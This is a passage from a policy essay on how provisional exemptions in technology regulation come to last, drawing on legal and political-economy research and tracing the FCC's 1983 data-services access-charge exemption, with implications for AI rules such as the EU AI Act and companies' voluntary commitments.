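# How Temporary Exceptions in Technology Regulation Become Permanent, and What This Means for AI

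## What a temporary exception is and how one can end

A temporary exception in technology regulation is an exemption from a rule, or a delay in applying one, that regulators or legislators describe as provisional when they grant it. They grant such exceptions when a technology is new, when they know little about its effects, or when they fear that a rule written for an older industry would destroy a young one. Many of these exceptions end on time, but some stay in force for decades. In 1983 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone service, exempted companies selling data services over phone lines from charges that long-distance carriers had to pay, and called the exemption temporary.

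Such exceptions can be undone, though people often conclude otherwise from cases like this. In 2016, for instance, India's telecoms regulator banned zero-rating, in which a mobile operator does not charge for data used by chosen apps or sites. How often exceptions last, and why, now matters for artificial intelligence, where lawmakers are writing or debating exceptions of almost every known form.

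### The forms an exception takes

The label "temporary exception" covers at least eight legal devices.

- In an agency exemption, a regulator excuses some firms from a requirement in advance, as the FCC did in 1983.
- Under non-enforcement, the rule stays in force but the agency announces that it will not act against violations for a while. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (2014) gives the example of US health plans that had to meet minimum coverage requirements from January 2014. The responsible agency said it would not enforce those requirements against certain plans for at least a year.
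- A statutory moratorium is a legal bar on making or enforcing certain rules for a stated period. In 1998 Congress barred US states from taxing internet access, and described the bar as temporary.
- A regulatory sandbox lets chosen firms operate under relaxed rules for a limited time, under supervision. Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, stresses that only a limited number of firms get this treatment. The Öko-Institut's *Regulatory Experiments Guide for Public Administrations*, from a German research institute, cites trials of self-driving vehicles. It defines the exemptions as "(initially) temporary", and the bracket leaves room for them to stay.
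- With a delayed start date, lawmakers pass a rule but postpone the day on which it begins to bind. Ranchordas calls the provision that does this a sunrise clause. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 with later dates for most of its duties.
- A grandfather clause keeps products or firms already on the market outside a new rule. The AI Act has one for certain AI systems, so long as their makers do not significantly change the design.
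- A safe harbour protects from liability those who meet stated conditions. US copyright law shields websites from liability for what their users upload, provided the sites remove infringing material when a rights holder complains.
- Governments sometimes accept a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges a company to make, in place of a rule. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, which no federal law required.

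Voluntary commitments fit the definition least well, since there is no rule to exempt the company from. They belong on the list because officials often present them as a stopgap until a rule is written, and they can remain in place after officials abandon the plan to write one.

### With an end date and without one

Some exceptions carry a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Others are called temporary but have no end date. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, a history and analysis of expiring laws in the United States, argues that the only formal difference between laws with an end date and laws without one is what happens if the legislature does nothing. The first kind expires and the second stays in force.

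The default matters because passing a law is hard. A federal statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Gersen thinks it "almost certainly easier to block the repeal of legislation than to pass new legislation". Elbridge Gerry made a similar point during a debate over import duties in the First Congress, arguing that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal. An end date therefore shifts the burden of acting from those who want to end an exception to those who want to keep it. Calling an exception temporary in a speech or an official explanation does not shift that burden. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies clearly announce how long a waiver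 will last, "even if indefinite".

American interim final rules show what can happen when a measure is provisional but has no end date. An agency that claims urgency can issue such a rule with immediate effect, take public comments afterwards, and then publish a final version. Under the general procedure, the interim version does not expire if the agency never publishes a final one. The American Action Forum's *Interim Final Rules*, a think tank's count from December 2020, found 1,392 significant interim rules issued since November 1993. Agencies had replaced 540 of them, and the other 852, or 61%, were still interim. The count includes rules from 2020 that agencies had hardly had time to finish, and because it follows each rule by its registration number, it may miss rules later repealed under a new number. It also covers interim rules of every kind, many of which impose duties rather than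 grant exceptions. Still, an earlier count by the law professor Michael Asimow found a roughly similar share, with between 42% and 53% of interim rules from three sample quarters remaining in place without a final version.

Even an exception with an end date may not end. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), writing for a British foundation that works with parliaments, note that expiry is automatic under some sunset clauses but depends on a vote under others. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of research on US states, concludes that sunset dates work when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice, and that otherwise they become symbolic deadlines.

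The length of a temporary law also matters. In Gersen's arithmetic, suppose a law is worth $v$ to a firm each year, and the firm applies a discount factor $\delta$ for each year it has to wait. A permanent law is then worth $v/(1-\delta)$, or $10v$ if $\delta$ is 0.9. At that discount factor, a law certain to lapse after three years is worth about $2.7v$, while one that lapses after ten is worth about $6.5v$, nearly two thirds as much as the permanent law. Gersen therefore expects interest groups to treat a law with a distant end date, in its early years, as if it were permanent.

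### Who can end one, and what it takes

Legislatures created the moratoria, delayed start dates, grandfather clauses and most of the safe harbours, and usually only legislatures can end them early. In the United States that takes a new statute. In the European Union, changing a regulation such as the AI Act takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council of member governments. A grandfather clause can also stop mattering when the products it covers wear out or leave the market. That is slow for a power station but could be quick for software, unless the makers keep selling the software because it is exempt.

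An agency that grants an exception by rule can also end it by rule. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a report for the US Congress, describes the steps. The agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. It must explain why it has changed its policy and address any earlier factual findings that contradict the new one. It must also consider "serious reliance interests", meaning the investments and habits people have built on the assumption that a legal position will continue. This duty probably makes old exceptions harder to end than new ones, because firms have had longer to build on them. The same steps generally apply when an agency postpones a rule it has already published, so in principle granting a delay takes as much procedure as ending one.

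In practice, granting an exception can be easier than withdrawing one. An agency may skip advance comment if it finds "good cause", for example in an emergency. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe frequent use of this route to loosen rules and extend compliance deadlines, often with immediate effect, so that industry benefits before any court reviews the change. An agency that wanted to withdraw an exception quickly could try the same route, but firms with money at stake would have a strong reason to sue.

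The remaining forms are easier to end. A sandbox permission usually has a fixed term, and the regulator can let it expire. Non-enforcement can end with an announcement, since the law was binding all along. A company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it chooses, but most critics of such commitments want a rule in their place, which would have to come from the legislature or an agency with the power to make one.

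Courts act only when somebody sues. They can strike down an exemption that an agency had no authority to grant, or one it adopted by the wrong procedure. In 2026 a federal court in Washington threw out much of an interim rule on immigration appeals because the Justice Department had wrongly skipped public comment, and the government appealed.

Courts have far less power over non-enforcement. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which death row prisoners challenged the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. The Congressional Research Service describes two possible ways around that presumption. First, Congress may have written guidelines for when the agency must act, as it did when it required the Secretary of Labor to sue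 over a union election after finding probable cause of a violation. Second, the agency's policy may be so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties, though few cases address this exception.

Congress can also use a "hammer" provision, which sets in advance what happens if an agency misses a deadline. For example, the statute may let the proposed rule take effect as it stands. A hammer provision for a delayed rule works roughly like a sunset clause for a moratorium, since in both cases the exception ends if no one acts.

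### Five endings

A temporary exception can lapse, be renewed, become permanent law, be revoked, or be replaced by a new rule. Gersen's history gives examples of the first four, but they come from temporary laws in general, not from exceptions for technology.

A temporary exception can lapse when its term ends, as the word "temporary" implies. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, then let the ban expire despite proposals to make it permanent. An exception can also be renewed, which extends its term. When parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, were due to expire, Congress first extended them for three months and then renewed most of them in March 2006. Renewal counts as an ending here because each one is a decision that lawmakers could have made differently, and the record of renewals shows who took part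 in the debate.

Conversion removes a temporary measure's expiration date and keeps its substance. Congress did this with a 1986 stopgap law that required bankrupt companies to keep paying their retirees' medical benefits. Revocation ends a measure before it is due to expire. Congress passed the first federal bankruptcy statute in 1800 for a five-year term, and an angry Congress repealed it after three. Gersen thinks early repeal of short-term laws is rare, since opponents can save their effort and wait. Replacement substitutes a different rule for the provisional one, as agencies did with those 540 interim rules.

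An exception is permanent if it has no end date and irreversible if nobody can end it in practice. Bankruptcy law shows that one implies little about the other. In 1841 Congress passed a bankruptcy statute with no end date, but repealed it in 1843. An English bankruptcy law of 1705 was meant to last three years, but repeated extensions kept it in force until 1732.

An exception is entrenched when it has become harder to end, legally or politically, than it was when it was granted, though ending it is still possible. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, says that policies last longer when they lead consumers or firms to make investments that are hard to undo. On that account, entrenchment comes in degrees, and judging it requires looking at the investments people have made, which the text of the law does not show.

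### Five questions for every case

An exception still in force after 40 years may be a failure of government, or it may be a good policy that was first labeled temporary out of caution. Five questions help to tell which.

1. What reason did the people who granted the exception state at the time? Orders, preambles and debates from the period count for more than later recollection.
2. Did that reason end, and if so when? If it still holds, the exception has not outlived its purpose, however old it is.
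3. Who defended the exception? The defenders may be the firms it was meant for, or users and officials who came to depend on it later.
4. What did ending it require? The answer might be a statute, a rulemaking, a lawsuit, or nothing but patience.
5. How did it end, if it did? Here the answer is one of the five endings, or that it has not ended.

The second question is the hardest to answer honestly because the stated reason for an exception can be vague, and the exception's defenders tend to find a new reason when the old one no longer applies.

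### The cases people remember

Exceptions that lasted are easier to study than those that lapsed on schedule, which leave little behind. A collection of famous temporary measures will therefore consist mostly of ones that survived, and will make survival look more common than it is. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes showed that choosing cases by their outcome can distort research. She tested the arguments of three well-known works of comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

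Research on government agencies went through the same correction. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found only 27 deaths. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this method misses every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. He instead listed the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62%. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it had changed its name, location and function, even if some of its work continued elsewhere, so his method tends to overstate deaths, while Kaufman's tends to understate them.

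Better sampling does not always find high death rates. A study of US federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found, by Patashnik's account, that about 15% die within 20 years, with the highest risk in the first decade. Agencies and programmes are not exceptions from rules, so neither percentage can be assumed to hold for exceptions. But the same method can be used to study them, by listing every exception granted and then checking what happened to each. Such lists are scarce for temporary laws. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, remarked on how few empirical studies existed despite a growing body of theory.

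### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks without having been built for any one of them. The exceptions that affect frontier AI, or AI more widely, are the delayed duties and the grandfather clause in the EU's AI Act, American bills and waivers that would suspend AI rules for a fixed term, and AI companies' voluntary commitments to governments. Hardly any of these is old enough to have ended in any of the five ways, so most of the evidence about how they might end must come from older technologies such as telephones and the internet.

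## Theories of why an exception outlasts its reason

### Inertia

The simplest explanation for why an exception outlives its reason is that ending it takes work that nobody does. In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can usually stop a law from passing. Suppose 50 senators favour an exception and 50 oppose it. An exception with no end date survives because its opponents lack the 60 votes to repeal it, while one with an end date lapses because its supporters lack the 60 votes to renew it. The same is true for any number of supporters from 41 to 59. In practice the range is narrower, because Congress can pass many tax and spending measures by simple majority and can attach a renewal to a bill that senators are unwilling to block.

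Lawmakers are short of time as well as votes. An expiry date forces them to look at an exception, and Gersen cites a study in which about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992 faced significant constraints on their agendas from expiring statutes. When an exception has no expiry date, lawmakers have to fit it in among all their other work, and they usually don't get to it unless something goes wrong.

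A temporary label also makes an exception easier to grant. Gersen distinguishes the political effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards, and he thinks a temporary law almost certainly takes less effort to pass because opponents have less to fear from it. So lawmakers probably grant more temporary exceptions than they would permanent ones, including some that would have failed as permanent proposals.

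Inertia can explain why an exception with no expiry date stays in force, but not why lawmakers repeatedly renew one that would otherwise expire, because somebody has to want each renewal enough to get it passed.

### The people who gain

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose an exemption saves ten firms $100 million a year and costs 100 million phone customers $200 million. The exemption does more harm than good, but each firm gains $10 million and each customer loses only $2. Any of the firms would pay for a lobbyist, while hardly any customer would write a letter, and each can hope that someone else will.

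Olson's account works best when firms already exist to ask for the exemption. The political scientist Paul Pierson, writing in the 1990s and in 2000, added that a policy can create its own supporters. An exemption lowers costs, so firms that could not otherwise have made a profit enter the market. They hire staff, sign contracts and attract customers who get used to the price. Ten years later, most members of the coalition defending the exemption did not exist when the regulator granted it. Pierson describes this as increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes continuing more attractive than turning back.

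Both accounts are easy to take too far, because opponents organise too. An exception that lets new firms undercut an established industry gives that industry a strong reason to lobby against it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a similar criticism of recent scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control. It argues that their feedback loops only reinforce the trend and leave out the resistance it would provoke. The paper's own list of social mechanisms includes both lock-in, in which an early choice becomes hard to reverse, and counter-mobilisation.

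### Not knowing who would lose

A change that would benefit most people can fail if they do not know in advance whether they will be among the winners. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows this with a simple example about tariff cuts. The same numbers work equally well for a vote among 100 people on ending an exception.

Forty of the 100 workers are already in the sector that would grow, and each would gain 0.2. The other 60 work in the sector that would shrink. Twenty of them would switch successfully and also gain 0.2, while the remaining 40 would lose 0.2. In total, 60 people would gain and 40 would lose, for a net gain of 4. If everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the change would pass 60 to 40.

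Now suppose the 60 know that 20 of them will do well but not which 20. Each of them expects

$$\frac{20 \times 0.2 - 40 \times 0.2}{60} \approx -0.067$$

and votes against. The change fails by 60 votes to 40, although everyone is rational, nobody is especially afraid of risk, and everyone knows that a majority would be glad of it afterwards.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to approve a change that hurts most of them. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, only 10 people start in the winning sector. Of the other 90, 20 would gain 0.3 and 70 would lose about 0.067, so each expects a small gain of 0.015 and everybody votes yes. Afterwards the 70 losers know who they are and can repeal the change at the next vote. If voters reject a change, they never learn who would have gained from it, so they have no reason to vote differently the next time. Voters therefore tend to correct mistaken changes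 but not mistaken refusals, which is why Fernandez and Rodrik find a bias towards the status quo.

This is hard to apply to temporary exceptions, because granting one is also a change. By the logic of the second example, an exception that hurts most people should end once they discover that it does. The mechanism protects an exception best when nobody has ever lived under the rule. If regulators exempt a technology from the start, its firms and users have no experience of the rule and can't be sure what ending the exemption would do. If regulators suspend an old rule for a few years, people remember how things worked before.

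*Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the article of the same title, gives another reason why a mistaken change might last. People move into the activities the change favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information at the start. This is close to Pierson's argument, and it weakens the claim that bad changes get reversed.

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters may reject a temporary change that they would have accepted as a permanent one. Adapting costs money up front, and people who expect the old arrangement to return have less time to earn it back. This could make it harder to end an exception by first suspending it on trial.

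A promise to compensate the losers may not win them over, because they know the winners could stop paying once the change had gone through. The result also depends on votes counting equally however strongly people feel. If lobbying were free and people lobbied in proportion to what they stood to gain, every change that raised total income would pass.

### Reliance in the courts

The duty of US agencies to consider reliance when they change a policy comes largely from three Supreme Court decisions.

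In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy need not prove that the new one is better, but must explain the change more fully if people have relied heavily on the old one.

Since 1978 the Labor Department had treated service advisers at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had designed their pay arrangements around the exemption. The department reversed itself in 2011. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new rule because the department had given almost no explanation for the change, even though dealers had relied on the exemption for decades. Two years later the Court held that the statute itself exempted the advisers.

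The third case matters most for anything labelled temporary. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned a programme that gave people brought to the United States as children renewable two-year protection from deportation. The memorandum creating the programme included a disclaimer that it conferred no substantive rights. The government argued that nobody could legitimately rely on such a programme. The Court answered that the short terms and the disclaimer might weaken a claim of reliance, but that the department still had to consider that reliance. It set aside the decision to end the programme.

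An agency can still end an exception after weighing people's reliance on it, and a phase-out can reduce the harm. The doctrine does not stop Congress from ending an exception, since one Congress cannot bind the next. It is hard to know how many exceptions have lasted due to the doctrine, because an agency that expects to lose in court may never propose the change.

### The spread of the technology

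In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies especially to exceptions. Early in a technology's life, changing it is easy, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, other products, skills and infrastructure depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. A regulator who grants an exception "until we know more" will therefore find the technology hard to change by the time that knowledge arrives. Collingridge recommended favouring technologies and decisions that are easy to correct later.

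Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routine can make a path difficult or impossible to reverse, so the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy group, instead emphasises in its comments on AI regulation that waiting has what it calls option value, because a regulator who waits can act on better information. It also wants any AI rules to include sunset clauses and periodic reviews. Waiting makes sense if knowledge about a technology grows faster than dependence on it, which will vary by technology.

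Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, modelled drug companies to test whether restoring compliance costs more than maintaining it. In the model, firms comply or cut corners, regulators inspect or hold back, and members of the public scrutinise firms or ignore them. Each population drifts towards whichever behaviour has the higher payoff, and firms that comply receive a subsidy. When 95% of firms complied at the start, a subsidy of 0.325 in the model's units was enough to put compliance above 90% at the end of the run. When 5% complied at the start, it took 0.35, about 8% more. With a subsidy below 0.30, compliance collapsed from both starting points, and above 0.40 it ended high from both.

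The gap arises partly because behaviour in this model spreads through imitation, so a practice that few firms follow grows slowly even when it is profitable. Polyak and Zdyrski note that the model does not have two stable states that a market could get stuck between. The run also covered about 150 years, and compliance in the model rises and falls in long cycles, so the level at any single date depends partly on the point in the cycle. Polyak and Zdyrski fitted eight constants to eight observation years, and four of the constants ended up at the limits they had set. The model is a reasonable illustration of how a lapse might be harder to undo than to prevent, but the 8% figure should not be relied on outside it.

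### What a run of renewals shows

A long string of renewals does not prove that an exception has become permanent in all but name, though people often cite it as proof. An exception can survive many renewals even if each one could have failed. If each renewal passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the exception survives $n$ rounds with probability $p^n$. Its chance of surviving eight rounds is 43% at $p = 0.9$, 17% at 0.8, and 0.4% at 0.5.

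Eight renewals in a row are good evidence that $p$ was not low, since any value below about 0.69 would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. Three renewals are much weaker evidence, because the same standard excludes only values below about 0.37.

That inference fails if someone chose the exception because it had lasted so long. If Congress tossed a coin for each of 1,000 exceptions at every renewal, about four would survive eight rounds, and people would write articles about those four.

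An exception can be renewed many times without becoming harder to end. If its chance of renewal is always 0.9, it will pass nine renewals on average before the first failure. The renewal rate can also rise with age when no single exception has become safer, because those with weak support drop out first. Suppose that half of 100 exceptions have strong support and a 0.9 chance at every renewal, and the other half have weak support and a 0.5 chance. Congress would on average renew 70 of the 100 in the first round, 53 of those 70 (76%) in the second, and about 43 of those 53 (81%) in the third. Similarly, the finding that US federal programmes run their highest risk of ending in the first decade could mean that programmes become harder to end as they age, or only that the weak ones end early.

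The length of the term also affects an exception's chance of surviving. If each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, an exception that comes up every year has a 36% chance of surviving 20 years, while one that comes up every ten years has a 90% chance because it needs only two renewals. If the annual exception does survive, though, its 20 renewals make the more impressive record. And if lawmakers extend an exception each year inside a large bill that they have to pass anyway, the renewals are hardly independent decisions, and counting them exaggerates how often anyone considered the exception.

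### The case for temporary laws

Gersen argues that lawmakers should normally choose temporary measures in fields full of uncertainty, even though the arguments above might suggest avoiding them. He begins with Alexander Hamilton, who defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Hamilton expected each new vote to make legislators deliberate again and give the opposition a chance to alert the public.

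Gersen adds three arguments about information. First, a legislature that has to decide twice can use what it learns in between, which is most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong. Second, people tend to overestimate new and vivid risks, and a temporary law lets politicians respond without committing themselves for decades. (The same presumably holds for exceptions that lawmakers grant in a burst of enthusiasm for a new industry.) Third, lobbyists usually know more than legislators, but they have a reason not to mislead them the first time if they must come back for a renewal. Venture capitalists do something similar when they invest in stages and keep the option of abandoning the project.

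He concedes that better information may go unused. Congress extended a targeted job tax credit and made it permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, though it later made the credit temporary again. But Congress also let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and it rewrote much of the Superfund law on toxic waste sites when that came up for renewal in 1986. In his reading, neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm.

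His other, more fundamental concession is that firms behave differently when they know a law will end. They may rush to use a temporary benefit before the deadline, which makes it look more effective than it would be in the long run. If they have to invest first, they may hold back, which makes the measure look useless. Lawmakers could then extend or drop the wrong exceptions.

Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) defends temporary law on different grounds, as a kind of nudge. If a law changes how people behave, the change may last after the law expires. If so, an exception can lapse on schedule and still have permanent effects.

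### Success or entrenchment

A simpler defence of long-lived exceptions is that they last because they work. A regulator exempts a new technology because nobody knows what a rule would do to it. The technology flourishes, the feared harms stay small, and people who were cautious at the start see no reason to impose the rule now. The original reason, ignorance, is gone, but the good results are a better reason to keep the exception. Lobbying by the beneficiaries proves little against this view, since people defend good policies too. Fernandez and Rodrik note that business in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms at first and became their staunchest defender once they were in place. The reforms had created these supporters and had also turned out well for them.

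So neither an exception's survival nor the presence of a lobby is enough to show which theory is right. Under both theories, an exception that still does its job should stay in force. The theories differ over exceptions that have stopped doing their job, so the best evidence is what lawmakers did after the case for an exception weakened, for example after an audit found no benefit, or after the young industry that needed protection had outgrown the old one. If they then narrowed or ended the exception, it had probably survived until then on its merits. If they kept it and found a new justification, as they did with the job tax credit, that suggests entrenchment.

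Where nobody has measured an exception's benefits, researchers can compare places that already have it with places that face the same technology, have similar goals, and are deciding for the first time, before any firms or users depend on it. If places with the exception keep it while most of those deciding for the first time decline to grant it, the exception persists partly because of its history. The comparison is less reliable when the places are poorly matched or when governments copy one another.

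However, keeping an entrenched exception can be the right decision even if granting it was a mistake, because firms may have built so much on it that ending it would now destroy more value than it saved. In that case, the useful lesson is about how to grant the next exception.

### When to write the binding rule

Legal scholars have argued about how long a regulator should wait before replacing an informal arrangement with a binding rule. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends warning firms of possible agency action instead of making a rule or bringing a case. He thinks such warnings work best when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, as with a newly invented technology or business model, and are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

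Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, argues that an agency's provisional reliance on threats instead of binding rules can "calcify". The Food and Drug Administration took this approach to computerised medical devices in the late 1980s and kept it while computing changed completely, until its warnings were stale and counterproductive. He says such inertia usually ends only after a tragedy or some other massive failure. The FCC, by contrast, began with threats to internet providers but soon wrote and enforced binding rules. Cortez recommends that agencies worried about acting too early bind firms anyway, and experiment with timing rules, which would include expiry dates, and with other ways of enforcing. He adds that any threats should be brief and a prelude to something binding.

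Two cases from one country cannot show how often threats go stale, and the FCC's later record complicates the contrast. A court struck down most of its internet rules in 2014. The agency adopted new ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and brought them back in 2024. An appeals court threw them out in January 2025. A binding rule evidently does not guarantee permanence or stability, although each reversal took place in public, with reasons opponents could challenge.

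Brito (2014) objects to threats because they let an agency make policy through statements it could never enforce, outside the procedures that would hold it accountable. In *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, Reid (2026) describes a recent example, the FCC chairman's public threats against television broadcasters, which culminated in the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel going off the air for a time. Reid calls the threats unlawful but finds that legal remedies work poorly even against threats this open. He proposes that companies that carry speech should have a duty to refuse such demands.

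Wu and Cortez disagree less about timing than they seem to. Wu's defence of agency threats holds only while the facts are unclear, so an agency that follows it has to notice when they become clear. The FDA's experience with software suggests that agencies can take decades to notice. Wu and Cortez would both get most of what they want if a warning set a date by which the agency must either propose a rule or explain why it will not. This would not satisfy Brito, because the agency would still be governing by threat until that date.

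## The 1983 telephone-charge exemption traced through its documents

Between 1983 and 1997 the FCC ruled at least four times on its exemption for data services and published its reasons each time. These documents show when the original reason stopped applying and what reason the commission gave instead. They also show that some common claims about the exemption are wrong, including the claim that the FCC declared it permanent.

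### Why data services did not pay

Long-distance calls in the early 1980s began and ended on the wires of local telephone companies, and long-distance carriers had to pay those companies to use them. The FCC's *MTS and WATS Market Structure* (1983) revised the commission's plan to replace an "existing potpourri" of payment methods with a single set of access charges, starting in January 1984. Households and businesses would pay a flat monthly amount for their lines, and long-distance carriers would pay much of the rest, largely by the minute.

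Enhanced service providers, such as CompuServe, sold computer services like databases and electronic mail over the phone. A customer dialled a local number and the provider's computer answered, so the local telephone company saw an ordinary local call, even if the data then travelled to another state. The provider paid for a business line, whose price typically did not depend on how long incoming calls lasted. Suppose such a line cost $50 a month and customers used it for 10,000 minutes in that month. At an access charge of 5 cents a minute, the provider would owe $500.

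The FCC wrote in 1983 that it had intended carrier charges to cover these companies too. It exempted them to avoid what it called rate shock, since some users' charges would have risen "as much as tenfold" at once, which could have threatened their viability. It added that local companies could not yet detect all the interstate traffic disguised as local calls, and that the charges should fall once more users were paying them. Carriers that already paid similar charges got no such relief because they had had time to adjust.

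The exemption was partial, and data companies still paid for their business lines, the flat subscriber charge, and a surcharge on certain private lines, which the FCC first set at $25 a month. It also had no expiry date. The passage that the FCC later cited to show it never intended a permanent exemption refers to a "transition" without giving an end date. Since the companies had never paid the full charge, nobody knew from experience how it would affect them. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, the status quo is most secure under this kind of uncertainty.

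### The attempt to end it

The FCC tried to end the exemption in June 1987, when it adopted a proposal titled *Amendment of the rules to eliminate interstate access charge exemption* (1987). It argued that rate shock had justified a temporary exemption but not a permanent one. Local networks cost the same to run whoever paid for them, so if data companies paid less, other users had to pay more.

The FCC's *Amendments of Part 69* (1988) records comments from 129 parties and replies from 35. Most of the regional Bell companies, which ran local service after the break-up of AT&T, supported the change. So did Michigan's and Florida's utility regulators, New York's attorney general and the National Consumers League. The last two argued that voice callers might be subsidising data users. Ameritech, one of the Bells, added that rate shock was no longer an excuse, since the exempt companies had known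 for years that the charges might come.

Data companies, computer makers and their customers opposed the charges. CompuServe and others said that charges would stifle a mass market just as it was forming, and Apple, IBM and Tandy agreed. The Association of Research Libraries objected on behalf of users, and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints asked the commission to weigh the social benefits before acting. The commission wrote that the NTIA, the federal government's own telecommunications adviser, "argues strenuously" against immediate charges.

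Telenet, a data network, estimated that data calls would add at most 2% to the minutes on which carriers paid the main access charge, so ending the exemption would cut long-distance rates by at most 0.5%. Telenet had an incentive to choose a low figure, but if its estimate was even roughly right, an individual telephone customer had almost nothing to gain from ending the exemption, while Telenet's own business was at risk.

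The FCC kept the exemption, mostly without rejecting its own argument of the year before. It relied on two recent developments. The Bells had just filed plans for Open Network Architecture, under which they would sell the parts of their networks separately to data companies, and those companies might have to rebuild their systems to use it. In March 1988 the court supervising the AT&T break-up had also let the Bells into parts of the information business. The commission thought new charges during these changes might disrupt services to the public, and it found that any discrimination in favour of data companies was reasonable for the present.

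Both developments were real, and it would have been sensible to wait a year or two for them to settle, but the commission could have written that wait into the rule. The Boston Computer Society, which spoke for users, had suggested keeping the exemption until the new network arrangements were in place and then phasing in the charges over 24 months. The National Consumers League mentioned a three-year phase-in. The commission noted that few supporters of the charges wanted them immediately, and concluded that many of the arguments for a transition were also arguments for deferral. That inference is weak because a transition, unlike an open-ended deferral, has a planned end.

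The commission then closed the docket. Telenet had complained that the open proceeding was making companies postpone their plans, and the commission agreed that leaving it open would add uncertainty. Any later attempt to end the exemption would need a new proposal and a new round of comments. In a footnote, the commission told the industry that it now had "actual notice" that the exemption was not permanent, but gave no date for ending it.

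Commissioner Patricia Diaz Dennis gave a grander reason in her concurrence. She quoted the commission's 1983 prediction of an "information age" full of new businesses, and presented it as what the commission had said when it exempted data services. In the 1983 order, the commission made that prediction while defending its new flat charges on telephone subscribers. It said in the next sentence that the public would need "a rational efficient pricing structure" to enjoy these benefits. Dennis used part of an argument for charging people what their lines cost to justify an exemption.

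### From "not yet" to "not this way"

The commission kept the exemption again in 1991, when it settled how the Bells should price the new network components. The question came up again in December 1996. By then the data companies were internet providers, and the local companies were complaining that long dial-up calls congested their switches.

This time the commission proposed from the start that internet providers should not pay access charges, and FCC (1997) confirmed this. The commission no longer cited rate shock. It reasoned instead that the charges were inefficient and did not reflect costs, so extending them would spread a bad system. It doubted that internet providers used the network as long-distance carriers did. It was not convinced that they cost the local companies money, since households were buying second lines to go online, and it found no serious outages caused by internet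 use. It also cited Congress's 1996 policy of keeping the internet free of regulation.

In 1997, 14 years after first exempting the industry from access charges, the commission repeated a phrase from the older debate, saying it wanted to avoid disrupting a "still-evolving" industry. But its reasoning had changed. In 1988 it had said that the time was wrong for access charges, whereas now it said that they might be the wrong way to price internet access even after it had reformed them.

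Next TV's *Dial-Up 'Subsidy'*, a trade-press article from the early 2000s, says this decision made the exemption permanent, and many others have repeated the claim. The FCC never used the word "permanent" in its discussion of internet providers. It wrote that the existing pricing structure "should remain in place", and in 1999 the FCC's *Common carrier services* described the decision as retaining the exemption. The commission could have reopened the matter at any time with a new proposal. Still, its 1997 summary of the 1983 decision no longer mentioned that the exemption had been provisional, so in substance a temporary exemption had become a permanent one.

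By 1999 the account of the original reason had changed. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman 1999), a staff paper, said the commission had exempted data companies in 1983 because they were not regulated carriers and did not use the local network as carriers did. That is close to the reasoning of 1997. In 1983, however, the commission had grouped data companies with carriers, noting that a carrier, a reseller or a data company might each make heavy interstate use of local lines. A reader who started with the staff paper would conclude that the exemption had rested on a principle from the start.

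The exemption mattered less and less after that. Most households moved from dial-up to broadband, and in 2011 the FCC began phasing out many of the per-minute charges.

### The exemption that ended

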